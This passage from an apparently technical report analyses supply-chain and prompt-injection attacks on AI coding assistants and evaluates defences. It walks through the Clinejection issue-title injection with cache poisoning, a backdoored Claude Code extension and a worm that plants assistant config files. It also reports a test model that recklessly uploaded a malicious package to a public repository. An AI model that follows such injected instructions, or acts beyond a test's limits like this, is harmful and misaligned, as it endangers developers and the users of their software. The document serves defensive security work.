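Outside security researchers noticed the change before Amazon did, and AWS credited them with the report in its original bulletin. That bulletin, preserved in TheNote's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described an attempted modification that had not affected users. AWS later updated the bulletin to acknowledge that customers had received the malicious code and tell them to remove the affected version.

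### Clinejection: from an issue title to a publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, running Claude, to sort incoming issues on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start this second agent by opening an issue, and that it could run shell commands. The agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code and had no publishing token.

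It did share a build cache with the job that published a new version each night. A build cache keeps downloaded packages between jobs to save time. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could use it:

- **An attacker publishes a tampered version of Cline** (all of these, in order)
  - A stranger's issue title reaches the sorting agent
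  - The model follows it and runs the attacker's code
  - The attacker's files replace entries in the shared cache
  - The nightly release job loads those files
  - The attacker's code reads a publishing token in that job
  - The token still works when the attacker uses it

The third step exploits how GitHub deletes cache entries. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries and write new ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted the excess entries only once a day. It then began deleting them immediately, which let an attacker finish within minutes.

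The nightly job's tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, because Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for both nightly and ordinary releases. The two extension marketplaces that Cline used tie a token to the publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, ties it to the package.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the harmless test code every time. He does not say how many times he tried, but an analyst could reasonably set the probability of "the model follows it" close to 1 for this set-up, well above the 0.2 in the worked example.

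Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so nobody noticed the mistake. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

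On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only changes were the version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent whose flaws Zhang and colleagues studied. The package was available for about eight hours, and Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

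Cline calls the payload benign and writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The second claim is too strong, given the 446 flaws covered in Zhang and colleagues' study. The same script could have installed malware just as easily.

The attacker probably used the issue-sorting agent, but this is unproven. Khan found failed release jobs from 31 January to 3 February with a pattern that his own public cache-poisoning tool leaves behind. He considers the agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline's report presents the agent as the cause but does not identify a malicious issue.

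Clinejection also exposes a weakness in the worked example's preferred control, moving the publishing token to a separate job, because Cline's token was already in one. An analyst who had checked only which secrets the sorting job held would have concluded that the job could not publish. The diagram has to show both jobs as processes and the cache as a data store between them. Under STRIDE per element, the extra process, the store and its two data flows add 15 candidate threats, including tampering with the cache.

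### Cursor's marketplace: a backdoored Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace in the Cursor editor delivered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a path in which the attacker never had to fool a model:

- **A malicious extension reaches Cursor's users** (all of these, in order)
  - A supplier, Fireworks, exposes an access key that Cursor had issued to it
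  - The key opens a store of recorded coding-agent sessions
  - Some of the recordings contain working credentials
  - Those credentials open internal tools that hold more credentials
  - One of these gives access to the marketplace's cache
  - Users install or update the extension

Cursor had shared the recordings with Fireworks for model training. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed in them. That was enough, because an attacker searching a large store needs only a few working keys. A vendor's archive of old sessions can hold any secret that a developer pasted into a request or an agent read from a file, but few teams would include it in a data flow diagram.

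The attacker added malicious code only to Cursor's cached copies, not to Anthropic's own release or to Open VSX, the public marketplace from which Cursor takes its extensions. A developer would therefore have seen the right name and publisher, but comparing the cached file with the copy on Open VSX should have revealed the tampering.

The bad copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it sent details of the computer to the attacker, added a key for remote login and tried to open a lasting connection. The connection needed administrator rights that the extension lacked on most machines, and errors in the malicious code also hindered it. The number of machines the attacker could enter was therefore probably much smaller than 5,000.

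Removing the extension left the login key and the background scripts in place, so the damage could still continue. In its first notice, Cursor named one malicious version and reported no evidence that others were affected, but two weeks later it listed two malicious versions.

### Nx Console: a stolen token and one person's right to publish

Nx Console is an editor extension for managing large software projects. It is not an AI product, but its compromise in May 2026 shows how an attack can pass from a package to a developer and then to an extension. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, gives the sequence:

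| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:20–19:26 | An attacker publishes 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from another project, TanStack |
| 11 May, 20:43 | An Nx contributor installs one of them, and malware steals the contributor's GitHub token |
| 11–16 May | The attacker uses the token in Nx's repositories |
| 18 May, 12:30 | The attacker uploads a malicious Nx Console to two marketplaces |
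| 18 May, 12:36 | A maintainer receives an automatic email about the upload |
| 18 May, 12:47 | The maintainer removes it from Microsoft's marketplace |
| 18 May, 13:09 | Open VSX removes it |

Hsu identifies four causes and judges that removing any one would have stopped the attack, so they are children of an AND node in an attack tree. TanStack's pipeline had a flaw. The contributor's project was configured to refuse packages less than seven days old, but its package manager was too old to support that setting and silently ignored it. Any program on the contributor's machine could obtain the GitHub token. One person could publish Nx Console without anyone else's approval.

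The ignored setting is an example of a safeguard that appears on the diagram but does not work in practice. The malicious package was 77 minutes old when the contributor installed it, so a working age limit would have stopped the attack before it reached Nx.

Provenance records, like those that SLSA relies on, would not have helped the contributor, because the attacker had published through TanStack's real pipeline and the malicious versions carried valid records. By contrast, StepSecurity, a company that sells pipeline security, found that Cline's tampered package had no provenance record and came from a person's account, although earlier releases had come from the automated pipeline. A provenance check can therefore catch an attacker who publishes with a stolen token, but it can miss one who has taken over the pipeline.

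The number of victims is uncertain by a factor of more than 200. Microsoft counted 28 installations, Open VSX counted 41 downloads, and Nx's own software recorded about 6,000 activations. Activations and installations measure different things, and Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may also leave out automatic updates.

### How one compromise reaches other projects

These attacks can spread because developers both install and publish software. A malicious extension reaches many developers at once, often through automatic updates, and runs with their permissions, so it can search their machines for secrets. The malware in Nx Console looked for GitHub and npm tokens, cloud credentials, login keys and the contents of an open password manager. Some of those secrets let the attacker publish other packages, which other developers may then install.

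A simple model shows when the attack grows. Suppose that *N* developers run the malicious code and a share *p* of them have a secret that can publish packages. Each such secret gives access to *k* packages, and *d* new developers install each bad package before someone removes it. The next round then reaches *N* × *m* developers, where

*m* = *p* × *k* × *d*

If *m* is above 1, each round is larger than the last. With invented values of *p* = 0.01, *k* = 2 and *d* = 100, *m* is 2, so 5,000 affected developers lead to 10,000 and then 20,000. If maintainers remove bad versions in half the time and installations arrive at a steady rate, *d* falls to 50 and *m* to 1, and the attack stops growing. Requiring a second person to approve each release has a similar effect because it makes a stolen secret less useful.

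The formula overstates later rounds because the same people install many packages. It also leaves out ordinary users, who may be harmed without spreading the attack.

A worm is malware that spreads automatically. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes one that spread in June 2026 without publishing a package. It used a stolen GitHub token to add settings files for coding assistants to every repository the victim could change. When another developer opened one of these repositories in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, the settings could start a program that stole credentials, in several cases without asking the developer. The worm reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

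Liu and colleagues had already planted commands in such files in a laboratory test. Their attack needed an agent to write the file, whereas Hades wrote it with a stolen token and needed an assistant or editor only to run it. For this kind of worm, *d* is the number of developers who open each repository, so a limit on the age of new packages would not reduce *d*.

### How much of the work AI did

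In most of these cases, ordinary credential theft or a misconfigured token gave the attacker access:

| Incident | How the attacker got in | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A token with inappropriate rights | The attacker wanted the assistant to do the damage, but the call failed |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A leaked npm token | Malware used developers' own assistants to search for and send out data |
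| Cline, February 2026 | Probably an issue processed by an agent | Probably the first access to the pipeline |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | A GitHub token stolen by a malicious package | Nothing in the break-in |
| Cursor, October 2026 | A key exposed by a supplier | Recorded agent sessions contained credentials |

The August 2025 attack was separate from the later one on Nx Console. StepSecurity calls the August attack the first known case in which malware used developers' AI command-line tools in this way. The attacker already had code on the machine, so the assistant saved the attacker effort but did not provide the access. StepSecurity found that the malware in the Nx Console attack also looked for Claude Code's settings.

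Of these attacks, only Clinejection probably began with prompt injection. A project that removed its coding agents but kept long-lived tokens and let one person publish releases alone would still be open to attacks like the one on Nx Console. A team that spends most of its threat modelling on prompt injection could therefore neglect the more common route in this small set of cases.

The agents still matter to the analysis because they add places where secrets collect, files that can start a program and tools that malware can use. An analyst can add these to the existing branches for stolen credentials and malicious packages, just as they can extend Ladisa and colleagues' tree.

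### Google's warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warned that attackers were targeting AI coding tools. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises the evidence, most of which concerns a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780. The group attacked packages on npm, PyPI (the main Python registry) and Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software environments.

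UNC6780's malware, Dustmaker, takes tokens from the memory of GitHub Actions runners. The attackers then publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. Dustmaker also hides files in the project folders that coding assistants use, where the files look like ordinary development clutter. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

VentureBeat reports that TeamPCP, a group Google calls UNC6780, advertised about 4,000 private GitHub repositories, and that GitHub confirmed that about 3,800 were stolen through a poisoned VS Code extension.

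This is good evidence that criminals want the credentials of AI tools and use the tools' folders as cover, but weaker evidence that AI has made supply-chain attacks more common. Google argues that assistants speed up development and have probably reduced scrutiny of outside packages, but this is an inference about developers' behaviour, and Google does not compare projects that use assistants with projects that don't. Google also sells security services and makes its own coding tools.

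Google attributes several later break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations to suspected North Korean state attackers, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). The attackers got in by deceiving people, then changed Claude Code's configuration files in internal repositories so that the tool downloaded a backdoor. In the attack tree, the configuration change belongs under persistence and spread, after initial access.

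### A malicious package without an outside attacker

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found that the model had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and had pursued its task recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what it did. The case is hard to fit into threat modelling, which is built around an adversary.

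To anyone who might have installed the package, the model was the attacker, even though no outsider had planted an instruction or stolen a password in the team's test.

STRIDE can still cover this, because Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat does not require an intruder. An analyst who draws the model as a process would consider elevation of privilege and could ask what happens if the model acts outside the test. But the diagram would probably have shown a closed environment, and the team would have found the error only by comparing the diagram with the running system.

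An attack tree needs a larger change, because its root is normally an attacker's goal. The analyst can put the harm there instead, as engineers do in the fault trees that preceded attack trees:

- **A test agent's malicious package reaches a public repository** (any one of these)
  - Without an outside attacker (all of these)
    - The test asks the model to attack software
    - The environment is connected to the internet
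    - The model treats real systems as simulated
  - Through a hijacked agent (all of these)
    - An outsider's text enters the context
    - The model follows it
    - The environment is connected to the internet

The probability rules still apply to this tree if the analyst accounts for the leaf that appears in both branches. The least-cost rule does not apply because the first branch is an accident, with no attacker looking for the cheapest route, so a team could not sensibly rank the branches by the attacker's cost.

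The shared leaf also shows which safeguards cover both cases. Blocking internet access works whether an outsider has hijacked the model or the model has misjudged its situation. A filter for hostile text would not have helped in Anthropic's test, because the people running the test gave the instructions.

### Missing base rates and unnoticed attacks

None of these reports gives the probability that a particular project will suffer such an attack, which would require knowing how many similar projects attackers tried to compromise and how many they left alone. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows on GitHub, and someone probably exploited a workflow at Cline, but the share of exploitable workflows that attackers enter is still unknown. An analyst can use the five known incidents to add missing steps to an attack tree, but should not derive a probability from them.

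Known attacks may also differ from undetected ones, because careful attackers leave fewer signs. The malicious code in both Amazon Q and Cursor's marketplace contained errors, and failed jobs at Cline caught Khan's attention. Attackers who only read secrets need not publish anything, so a project that checks every release could miss them. After the incident, Cline compared its published versions with its source code and authorised build runs. That comparison is strong evidence that nobody had tampered with another release, but it cannot show whether anyone else had copied a token.

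Early reports deserve particular caution. AWS and Cursor each understated the problem in their first accounts, and Cline wrongly told Khan that it had revoked every token. All three companies corrected themselves within days or weeks. An analyst who copied these first accounts into a threat model would have recorded an attempted change, a revoked token and a single bad version of an extension.

Detection often depended on luck. Nx had evidence of the intruder in its audit log for a week but noticed only because a maintainer read a routine email. Hsu writes that most teams do not run monitoring that would have raised an alarm, so the lack of a reported attack on such a team is weak evidence that none took place.

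## Tests of the defences

A defence can stop every attack in a fixed test and still fail once attackers adapt their text to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences, often raising the success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Those attackers knew how each defence worked, so the figures are for a worst case. Anyone choosing controls from a threat model should still check whether the attacker in a test could adapt.

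### Filtering text and vetting files

A filter examines outside text before the model receives it and removes or flags anything that looks like an instruction. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested several filters against a standard attack and against an attacker that used a language model to rewrite the injection six times. The attacker learned only whether each version had worked. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model:

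| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is old and easily fooled. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's figure rose only to 4.6%. But on every model, the agent completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI, because they also removed harmless text that it needed.

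Filters worked worst when the agent's actions depended on outside text rather than the user's request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request fully specified the task, and in 54.2% when it told the agent to do whatever a document asked. A hostile instruction in such a document can look like part of the task. "Fix this issue" is close to this second kind of request, so filters may be weak on typical coding jobs.

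*SIEVE* (2025) reports a smaller effect, with attack success rising from 5.94% to 7.5% when the attacker knew the defence's scoring rules. However, that attacker rewrote each injection only once, and a real one could keep trying.

Vetting applies to material with a known publisher, such as instruction files, plugins and MCP servers. Gumbley and Ryan advise teams to examine MCP servers and rule files as carefully as software libraries, but they do not test how much this helps. Vetting takes reviewers' time and cannot cover an issue that a stranger posts after the review. As Plugin4Shell showed, it also protects only users who receive the vetted version.

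Other defences still depend on vetting. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains OpenAI's models to resist injection, but assumes that attackers cannot change a user's instruction file for the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Neither paper's results therefore cover a poisoned rule file or tool description that got past vetting.

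### Training and instructions for the model

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trains to attack other models. It places an injection in a tool result or a file, observes how the defending model responds and revises the text. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task, which discourages it from refusing work to stay safe. As each model improves, the other trains against a stronger opponent.

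OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed its hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Direct injection comes from the user, so this result is weaker evidence that the model resists hostile text in an issue. The training adds no checks while the agent works, but it leaves the model vulnerable to attacks discovered later. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

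A team that rents a model cannot retrain it, but it can add security instructions to the system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates such instructions automatically. A language model reviews known attacks, notes a sign that could have revealed each one, such as a command or a file path, and merges the signs into one document. In another version, the model starts from recorded failures and works out why the agent complied. The document has at most 10,000 characters after a fixed opening that tells the agent to refuse harmful requests outright. It stays in the prompt throughout the session.

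The researchers tested SkillShield with six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful coding requests, using half the cases to write the documents and the other half to test them. Without a defence, 67.4% of the requests to run harmful code succeeded. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests, reduced this to 42.7%. SkillShield's results depended on how many kinds of attack one document had to cover:

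| Scope of the document | Written from known attacks | Written from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| All classes of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| A group of related classes | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| One class | 14.5% | 10.1% |

A team can achieve the low figures in the last row only if it knows the class of attack in advance, which is unrealistic for a general coding agent. With the broadest document, SkillShield roughly matched Llama Guard 3. The 40.1% figure is low largely because of one model, GPT-oss-120B, which refused almost nothing but failed to complete 92.5% of the attacks it attempted. The other five models averaged 46.7%. The broadest document did better against requests to write malware, lowering the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10.

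Some of the loss at broader scopes came from the merging. When the researchers joined the single-class documents for each group and cut the result to the same length, attack success fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. A team writing such instructions by hand should probably keep concrete rules rather than condense them into general advice.

SkillShield adds about 2,400 tokens (units of text) to the prompt, or 2.4–12% of the total in a typical ten-step session. With documents written from known attacks, the models refused on average at most 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks, but one document written from failures made one model refuse 16.3%. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents still completed the tasks they accepted.

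They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the document. When they reworded requests as role-play, the attack success rate against the broad document written from failures rose to 47.8%, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard 3. The harmful instruction always came in the user's request, never from a project file or an issue, so these figures cannot replace the worked example's value for "the model follows it". Rules that flag suspicious commands would probably miss the harmless-looking sequences in *MOSAIC*.

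### Approval by the developer

An approval prompt can stop a harmful action only if the developer recognises the harm. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve about 93% of prompts and pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the 93% does not measure how likely users are to approve an attack. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully.

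*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains. Some of the prompts in GhostApproval were worse, because they named the wrong file.

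*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it comes too late to stop a command that sends out a key in a second.

Editors reduce approval prompts by remembering approvals or by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that remembered approvals silently extend what the agent may do, and that sandboxing works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

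### Sandboxes and information-flow control

A sandbox applies the same limits whatever the agent has just read, which makes those limits hard to choose. For example, fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but the URL could contain a stolen key. Blocking the site would prevent this theft but also stop ordinary work.

Information-flow control instead bases the limits on where data came from. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*), and a list of people who may read it. Combined data are untrusted if any of the inputs were, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read the combination.

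Each action also has a limit. If ℓ is the label of everything that influenced the action and ℓₘₐₓ is the strictest label the action accepts, the program allows the action only when

ℓ ⊑ ℓₘₐₓ

where ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". Suppose publishing a package accepts only *T*. Once a stranger's issue enters the context, the label becomes *U*, and the program refuses to publish whatever the model has decided. This addresses the confused deputy directly, because the check considers whose text influenced the request as well as whose account sent it.

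The rule, applied naively, would make an agent nearly useless after it read one issue. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which hides untrusted text in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the main model needs information about the text, a second model with no tools reads it and can return a restricted answer. A single yes or no, for example, leaves little room for a hostile instruction.

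FIDES was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The number of successful injections fell from 152 without protection to zero with FIDES's checks on. But FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is relative to a simpler agent under the same kind of checks, which averaged 42%. The test used a fixed attack, although rewording an attack does not change the label of its text. None of the tasks involved coding.

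Later tests used attackers who adapt to the defence. Ma and colleagues found that systems limiting an agent's tools or data flows mostly withstood these attacks. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use for each task, let 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeed. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written adaptive attack was no more successful, at 2.6%.

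The two studies differ on how much Progent reduces task completion. Ma and colleagues found that it fell by at most 7 percentage points. The other study found that completion of messaging tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, with about 15 times as many model calls. It used a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference. Rigid designs can reduce task completion even further. CaMeL, which uses the user's request to fix the permitted flow of data, was the most effective defence overall in *AutoDojo*, but *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites another test in which it completed none of the open-ended tasks.

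Their own system learns what an agent normally does and blocks departures from it. It stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. Because it needs a regular pattern of work, it would be better suited to a bot that only sorts issues than to an agent that does whatever a developer asks.

Flowsh, a system by Kim and colleagues, applies information-flow control to the command shell, which coding agents depend on. It runs each command in a sandbox and records the files and network sources the command reads. It holds back file changes until the command ends and then checks the labels, and it checks network requests before sending them.

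The researchers compared Flowsh with three sandbox settings, all using GPT-6.2 Sol. The standard sandbox combined profiles from Claude Code's cloud and local versions. The tasks were 17 office and software jobs and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. For tests with approvals, they assumed an approver who refused every attack and allowed everything else.

| Control | Attack success, no approvals | Office and software jobs completed, no approvals | Terminal-Bench completed, no approvals | Terminal-Bench completed, with approvals | Requests per completed Terminal-Bench task |
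|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 67.8% | 0.4 |

In the attack test, the attacker dictated everything the model did once hostile text reached it. This is harsher than a test in which the attacker can only reword the text. In an attack tree, it sets the probability that the model follows the hostile text to 1. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks. The standard sandbox failed against an attack that wrote a VS Code task file, the kind of file that Embrace The Red had found Copilot could change.

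Fewer approval requests may also make approval work better. A developer who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would face about 194 requests with no limits and about 9 with Flowsh. In 39 of 45 attack runs with approvals, Flowsh's first request was about the attack. Real developers, unlike the perfect approver, will still make mistakes.

Flowsh fails mainly on tasks that combine outsiders' text with private data. Without approvals, it completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but just 6 of 27 that mixed untrusted and private data. An agent fixing a customer's bug report in a company's private code would often have to mix the two. An open-source project has less private data to protect, and Flowsh completed all 6 runs with untrusted but public data. Tasks also took 17–34% longer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes such delays as a barrier to using information-flow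 control where speed matters.

Flowsh leaves two supply-chain threats open. In the Terminal-Bench tests, it treated package repositories as trusted, so it would have trusted a compromised package like TanStack's. It also let an agent that had read untrusted text write inside the task's own folder, as any coding agent must, so the agent could have added a backdoor to the project's source code. Flowsh therefore protects better against privilege escalation and data theft than against malicious code injection, and code still needs review.

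### Tokens, separate jobs and releases

The evidence on release controls comes mainly from incidents and disclosed flaws. These reveal how a control can fail, but they do not measure how often it works or how it fares against an attacker who adapts. The likely effects and costs are:

| Control | Threat it removes | Threat it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Use of a stolen token days later | Misuse while the job runs | A change to the release set-up |
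| Narrow token | Publishing outside the token's scope | A malicious release within it | Separate publishers or packages |
| No secrets in the job that reads outsiders' text | Direct theft of those secrets | Attacks through anything the jobs share | More configuration and some repeated work |
| Signed build records | Unnoticed releases from outside the pipeline, if users check | Malicious code that passes through the pipeline | Little per release, but users must check |
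| Approval by a second person | A release from one stolen account | A change that both people miss | Another person's time for every release |

Cline's case shows the limits of short-lived tokens. The attacker used a stolen token eight days after Khan disclosed the flaw, so a token that expired within an hour would probably have been useless. But if the attacker's code was running in the release job, it could have published a release before even a short-lived token expired.

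Splitting jobs works only if no job can write to anything that another job reads. Cline's build cache and the folder in OpenAI's workflow were both shared in this way. The model key usually has to stay in the agent's job, so it should have a spending limit.

Human review is the last chance to catch a backdoor in code that the agent had permission to write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Code with a backdoor can still pass every test. Reviewers could therefore spend most of their time on changes that the requested task does not explain, such as a new network connection in a fix for a display error.

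### Better models or fewer rights

Researchers disagree about which defences to prioritise. Some expect training to make successful injection rare, while others argue that only limits on an agent's permissions give assurance, because an attacker can retry until an injection succeeds.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide strong evidence for both. They built 100 scenarios in which an injection had to make a model call an unrelated tool, and had 16 cooperating AI agents search for text that worked. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the first 150 tries in 3% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted in every scenario. Training also protects against attacks that limits on rights cannot stop, such as placing a backdoor in a folder that the agent must be able to edit.

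But Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 87% when the attacker was Argon instead of an older model, and then to 66% when the attackers could use all 320 tries. Newer models therefore help attackers as well as defenders. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in at most 5% of scenarios.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real product. The unrelated tool calls were mostly harmless, so they gave the models fewer signs of an attack, and the attackers received a score for each partial success. The researchers had also switched off Google's separate safeguards. In another test with those safeguards on, the attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

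A model's resistance can also depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 coding attacks in its February test, did far worse when it controlled a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A team that gives its coding agent control of a browser therefore cannot rely on the coding result.

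The best evidence for limiting rights is that Flowsh blocked every attack even when the attacker controlled the model completely. In the worked example's pipeline branch, limiting the job's rights lowers the probability of a successful attack more than the model's resistance does. If the model resists a persistent attacker 66% of the time and the job keeps its rights, the probability is 0.5 × 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.085. If the model always obeys the attacker but the chance that the job can publish falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the probability is 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.025. The 0.05 is a guess that a maintainer can check.

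Willison (2026) argues that where an attack is possible, the only safe way to run an agent unattended is in a sandbox with restricted network access and no exposed credentials. Such limits can also fail, as when Gemini CLI processed an outsider's file before its sandbox was in place. But a fault like this can have a definite fix, whereas training only makes the model less likely to obey malicious instructions.

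The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps "not rely on model-hardening alone", and OpenAI's researchers also consider the problem unsolved. For a project choosing controls, the number of tasks each limit would block is a better guide than the general dispute. An agent that sorts issues never needs to publish a package, so removing that right blocks none of its work and should come first. An agent that fixes bugs has to edit code after reading strangers' reports, so the project still depends on a model that resists attack and a careful reviewer.

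## How well people and language models find threats with these methods

Researchers have tested how well people find threats with STRIDE, usually by giving student teams a description of a system and comparing the threats they report with an expert list. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team reported. If 40 threats exist and a team reports 10, of which 8 are correct, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2.

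### Students missed most of the threats

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers, which had no security controls yet. Each team drew a data flow diagram, applied STRIDE per element and used a catalogue of 12 threat trees to find specific threats.

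The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81, but average recall was 0.36. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats.

Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not realise how many threats they had missed. Teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to find more of them, so an analyst who thinks STRIDE is easy may have missed some.

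Finding one correct threat took an average of 33 minutes of one person's time. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst would need 7 to 26 working days to apply every relevant threat to every element of the teams' diagrams. At the same average rates, analysing the 19 elements in the worked example's first diagram would take about four weeks.

The students saved time by analysing similar elements together. This shortcut is risky with a coding assistant, because a developer's request and an issue filed by a stranger both reach the model as text, and an analyst who merges the two flows no longer tracks who wrote each one.

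In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and they found 0.5 correct threats an hour, compared with 1.8 before. Recall was 0.31 and precision 0.76. These figures are rough because there were only four teams, but they are no evidence that a more developed system is easier to analyse.

STRIDE still improved the teams' work. Before the analysis, the third-year teams assumed that some form of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, secure channels for sending them and sessions that expire.

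The recall figures measure how much of the catalogue of threat trees each team covered. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it was an applicable leaf in one of the trees and the team had not reported it. The trees are older than the term "prompt injection", so a team using them to analyse a coding assistant could achieve high recall and still overlook prompt injection, the assistant's most distinctive threat.

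### STRIDE per element and per interaction

STRIDE per interaction should make a confused deputy easier to notice, but experiments have not shown that it finds more threats overall. In one experiment, 110 master's students applied either STRIDE per element or STRIDE per interaction to a home-monitoring system. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students.

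| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

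The hourly rates are for whole teams, so they are not comparable with the 1.8 threats per person-hour in the newspaper study.

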